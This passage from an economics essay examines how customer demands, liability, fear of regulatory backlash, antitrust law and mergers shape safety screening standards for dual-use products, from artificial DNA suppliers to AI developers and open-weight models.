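Firms that can't restrain themselves individually might accept a common standard if their customers insisted on it. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, a working paper from about 2012, Engelhardt and Maurer model this for suppliers of dual-use products. Their main example is artificial DNA, which pharmaceutical companies need for research and terrorists might use to make a virus. In the model, customers choose a safety standard, such as how carefully suppliers screen orders, and the suppliers' prices then reflect the cost of screening and their expected liability.

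If suppliers are liable for all the harm and customers have no reason to fear new regulation, customers choose the screening standard that is best for society. Weak screening would raise suppliers' liability costs and therefore their prices, so customers want neither too little screening nor too much. If suppliers pay for only part of the harm, customers choose a standard that is too weak.

Companies may also fear a backlash, in which a disaster leads the government to shut down or cripple the whole industry. Engelhardt and Maurer find that this fear doesn't make up for incomplete liability, because customers count only their own lost profits and not what the public loses when useful products disappear.

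Suppose stricter screening costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster does $1.5 billion of harm to its victims. If the government then closes the industry, the customers lose $500 million in profit and the public loses products worth another $1 billion. The table shows the expected yearly benefit of the screening.

| Liability and backlash | Benefit to the customers | Benefit to society | Do the customers demand it? |
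|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, no backlash | $0 | $15 million | No |
| No liability, backlash | $5 million | $30 million | No |
| Full liability, no backlash | $15 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Full liability, backlash | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |

Fear of backlash raises standards somewhat, because it gives customers a reason to spend up to $5 million. But it raises the benefit to society by more, so the gap between what customers will spend and what society would gain grows from $15 million to $25 million. Customers with more market power come closer to the right standard because they receive more of the value that a shutdown would destroy.

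A customer that insists on screening gains little if its supplier also sells to others without it, since an intelligent attacker will look for the weakest standard. Engelhardt and Maurer show that a large customer may be able to prevent this by buying only from suppliers that apply its standard to every sale. A supplier that kept a weaker standard for small customers would lose the large one and might not sell enough to survive. The small customers then have to accept the stricter standard. The American government used its purchasing power in this way to make a foreign company, Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, screen all its customers.

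Suppliers' proposals may indicate how much a standard costs. In the artificial DNA industry, established and mostly American firms proposed a weaker standard than a group of newer European firms did. The paper argues that a weak standard can keep new firms out because it leaves each supplier with a larger liability risk, which takes more sales to cover. If newcomers favour a strict standard, customers can infer that it is affordable. This part of the theory is unfinished. The paper illustrates it with a graph but does not prove it, and its abstract describes incumbents using a high standard, not a low one.

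Large banks, cloud companies and governments could make similar demands of AI developers, for instance by buying only from firms that vet everyone who uses their strongest cyber tools. This would work best if a few closed developers depended on the same large customers. It would have little influence on a company that publishes its weights and earns its money elsewhere. Developers might also comply too late, after an adequate open model had become available.

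### Agreements between competitors and mergers

Developers could also agree on a standard directly, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or output. The earlier market shows why. If the three firms agreed to sell only 45 uses between them, the price would rise from 32.5 to 55 and their total profit from about 1,519 to 2,025. They would gain from this agreement even if the model did no harm, so they could easily present a cartel as a safety measure.

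An agreement on how to screen customers is easier to defend under antitrust law, because it need not reduce sales to honest users. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and work on standards under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to limit the speed of research would be even harder to distinguish from an agreement to restrict output, because it would delay better products.

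Even genuine standards can weaken competition. Engelhardt and Maurer cite a model in which electricity firms that agree on a pollution standard also produce less and earn more. They also cite research suggesting that the forestry, fishing, clothing and coffee industries created their own standards to keep stricter, activist-backed ones from becoming dominant. A shared screening system in AI also makes wrongful refusals more harmful. If all three firms use the same list of rejected applicants, a defender whom one firm wrongly refuses cannot get access from the other two.

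A merger would restore joint control without an agreement. The race models give some support for merging, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But if the three firms in the example merged, users' own gain would fall from about 2,278 to 1,012.5. Total welfare would rise only if each use did more than about 34 in harm, and even then users would be worse off unless they were among the people spared that harm.

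The possible loss to AI users is large. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from 2025 in which closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, which reached about 90 per cent of their performance. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the world economy.

A merger between closed developers would also not affect open-weight rivals. Governments could try to ban those rivals, but Taboga argues that a general ban would deny companies cheap models and protect domestic suppliers from competition. He favours separate rules for foreign services and for open models that a company runs on its own machines, since those models need not send data abroad. Separate rules would address the risk of foreign surveillance, but they wouldn't make the capability scarce again, because an attacker can run the same weights.
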